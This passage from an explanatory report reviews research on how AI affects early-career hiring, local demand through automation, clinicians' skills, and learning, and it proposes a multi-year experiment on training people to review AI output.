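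OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that likewise found AI did not explain the rise among young graduates and pointed to remote work instead.

These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop isn't counted as unemployed, so unemployment figures don't show whether young people find the work that would have trained them. The figures also exclude anyone who has stopped looking for work.

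Government records are more useful here because they count hires. In *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, Tucker compares combinations of industry and state. In the fifth of these that were most exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer people aged 22 to 24. This doesn't establish that AI caused the decline, since industries that can use AI can often use remote work too.

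### When one firm's automation shrinks another's market

All these studies compare groups of workers, so they could miss an effect that spreads through the whole economy. Banerjee and Wang (2026) describe such an effect with a mathematical model in *The Reverse Big Push*. Workers spend part of their wages on local services, so if many firms automate, local customers have less to spend, and firms that kept their staff may no longer be able to afford them. The title refers to an older theory in which factories that open together pay enough wages to create demand for one another's products.

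In the model, a firm that keeps its staff earns more from each extra customer, because people can customise the service and vouch for it. But it has to pay them even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI only when it uses it, so it can survive in a smaller market.

In a worked example using the paper's central figures, each firm in a town has a payroll of £100,000 and could save £37,500 of it by automating. A firm that keeps its full staff earns 15p more from every pound of demand than it would if it automated. When all firms keep their staff, demand is £261,000 per firm, so the staff bring in an extra £39,150, which is more than the £37,500 saved by automating. If every firm automates, the town loses wages and demand falls to about £238,000 per firm. Keeping the staff would then bring in only £35,700 extra, so no firm wants to rehire them. Both situations can last, and firms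 may automate simply because they expect others to.

Several conditions have to hold for a town to get stuck in this way:

- Staff must bring in more from a growing market than AI would. Where AI does at least as well, a firm has no reason to wait for demand to recover.
- The wages that workers lose must have supported local demand, and not much of that spending can come back through new jobs nearby.
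- Wages must not fall so far that rehiring becomes cheap again.
- The saving from automation has to lie within a certain range. If it is small, every firm keeps its staff, and if it is large, every firm automates whatever the others do.

That last range is narrow, running from 35.9% to 39.2% of payroll with the central figures. Under other assumptions in the paper it is between about one and eight percentage points wide, and it shrinks further when wages adjust. Banerjee and Wang took the ratio of revenue to payroll from official statistics, but they chose the 15p advantage for illustration and don't present the exercise as an estimate. Nobody has shown that any town is in this position.

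The model still shows a gap in the case for augmentation. A firm could choose a tool that makes its workers more valuable and lose them anyway because its customers worked for firms that chose differently. The model ranks outcomes only by their effect on the local economy, where payments to a distant AI company count as a loss.

### Skills that fade without practice

Workers who keep their jobs can still lose their skills. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. After that, doctors used the AI in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date.

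The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

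Other explanations are possible, because the study did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The results of examinations with AI also suggest that other factors may have played a part. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than before AI arrived. Either their skills had faded by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

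The system in the Polish study also only marked places on a screen, so a doctor who uses it still performs the whole examination. A clerk who receives a finished letter from generative AI practises much less of the job. Skills might therefore fade faster with generative AI, but the Polish study can't show whether they do.

### Learning with generative AI

Experiments on learning can separate cause and effect better because researchers decide who gets the AI and then take it away. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. One group used a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that teachers had designed to give hints but not answers, and a third had only books and notes.

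During practice, students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127% better. When all of them then took an exam without help, those who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor version removed most of this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students without AI, so higher practice scores with AI did not mean that students had learned more.

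Adults learning a work skill showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished only slightly faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

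The developers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or checked their own understanding scored 65% or more. In this report's terms, learning was associated with augmentation in use rather than delegation. But the developers chose their own approach, and curious people may both ask more questions and learn more. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in finding that AI impairs learning.

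AI can also teach well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and designed it to take students through one step at a time. The tests came straight after each lesson, so they didn't measure how much students remembered months later.

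Some evidence of learning also comes from the workplace. In the call centre that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, support agents who had used an AI tool still dealt with customers faster during its outages than they had before its introduction. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. This is encouraging for the clerk who edits suggested replies, but handling a customer faster is a different skill from noticing that a suggestion is wrong.

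### Where the next reviewers will come from

The three reviewers at the letter-writing office can stay in their jobs, so the office might not notice for years that nobody is trained to succeed them.

Gan (2026) models this delay in *Execution and Evaluation*. Execution means producing a first version of something, and evaluation means judging whether it is right. Juniors learn to evaluate by executing, making mistakes and finding out what a correct result requires. If AI takes over execution, entry-level employment falls at once, but the number of trained evaluators falls only when the missing juniors would have become senior.

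Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior people. About 3.3% leave each year, and juniors who started ten years earlier replace them. If employers halve their intake of juniors today, there will still be 1,000 seniors in ten years. Ten years after that there will be about 860, and the number will keep falling towards 500. Once employers notice the shortage, training replacements will take another ten years.

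Counting seniors could also miss a fall in quality. In Gan's model, each person's judgment depends on how much execution they have done and fades without it. A profession could therefore keep all 1,000 seniors while each becomes worse at finding errors. Bainbridge had the same worry about the successors of the first control-room operators, and the Polish result may be an early sign of this decline.

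The evidence for the model is still thin. Gan used AI to score more than 19,000 descriptions of work tasks for how much execution they involve, and checked a sample against human ratings. White-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no shift after 2022, so the pattern began long before generative AI. A test for larger losses among entry-age workers found none, though it did not measure hiring. The main prediction, a later shortage of evaluators, remains untested. The model predicts an ample supply of good reviewers in 2026, so such a supply doesn't count against it.

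### Whether AI can train its own overseers

If AI can teach physics, it might also teach people to check AI. A trainee clerk could practise on hundreds of letters with known mistakes and get an explanation after each one. She might see more false refund promises in a month than her predecessors saw in years. This training could shorten the ten-year delay in the example above.

The difficulty is who would pay for it. In the past, a trainee's letters covered most of her wages. Suppose she earned £25,000 a year, wrote letters worth £20,000 a year and needed three years to become fully skilled. Training her cost the company £15,000 in total. If AI can now write the same letters for almost nothing, so that her work is worth only £5,000 a year, three years of training cost £60,000. An AI tutor that cut the training to one year would reduce the cost to £20,000, still more than before. The company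 would also lose its investment if a competitor hired her as soon as she was trained.

In Lambert and Schindler's model of remote work, anything that makes juniors learn faster makes them more attractive to hire. AI could therefore increase junior hiring by speeding up training, but it could also reduce hiring by doing juniors' work. Existing data don't show which effect will be larger.

Settling the question would take an experiment that follows beginners for years. Employers could randomly assign new recruits to work without AI for their first year, to use AI that supplies finished drafts, or to use AI that coaches them without writing the draft. Every year, all recruits would review the same mixture of sound and faulty drafts without help, so researchers could compare their detection and false alarm rates. The faults should include some that no training exercise had covered. Researchers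 should also test people who leave, since those who learn least may leave first.

Such a study would need only about 100 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of eight points, if detection rates among recruits have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half are likely to drop out within five years, it should start with 200 in each group. For experienced staff, hospitals could randomly choose which doctors have regular weeks without AI, hold the workload steady, and measure doctors' unaided performance over several years. That would show whether the fall in Poland was a loss of skill, and whether ordinary practice without AI is enough to prevent such a loss.
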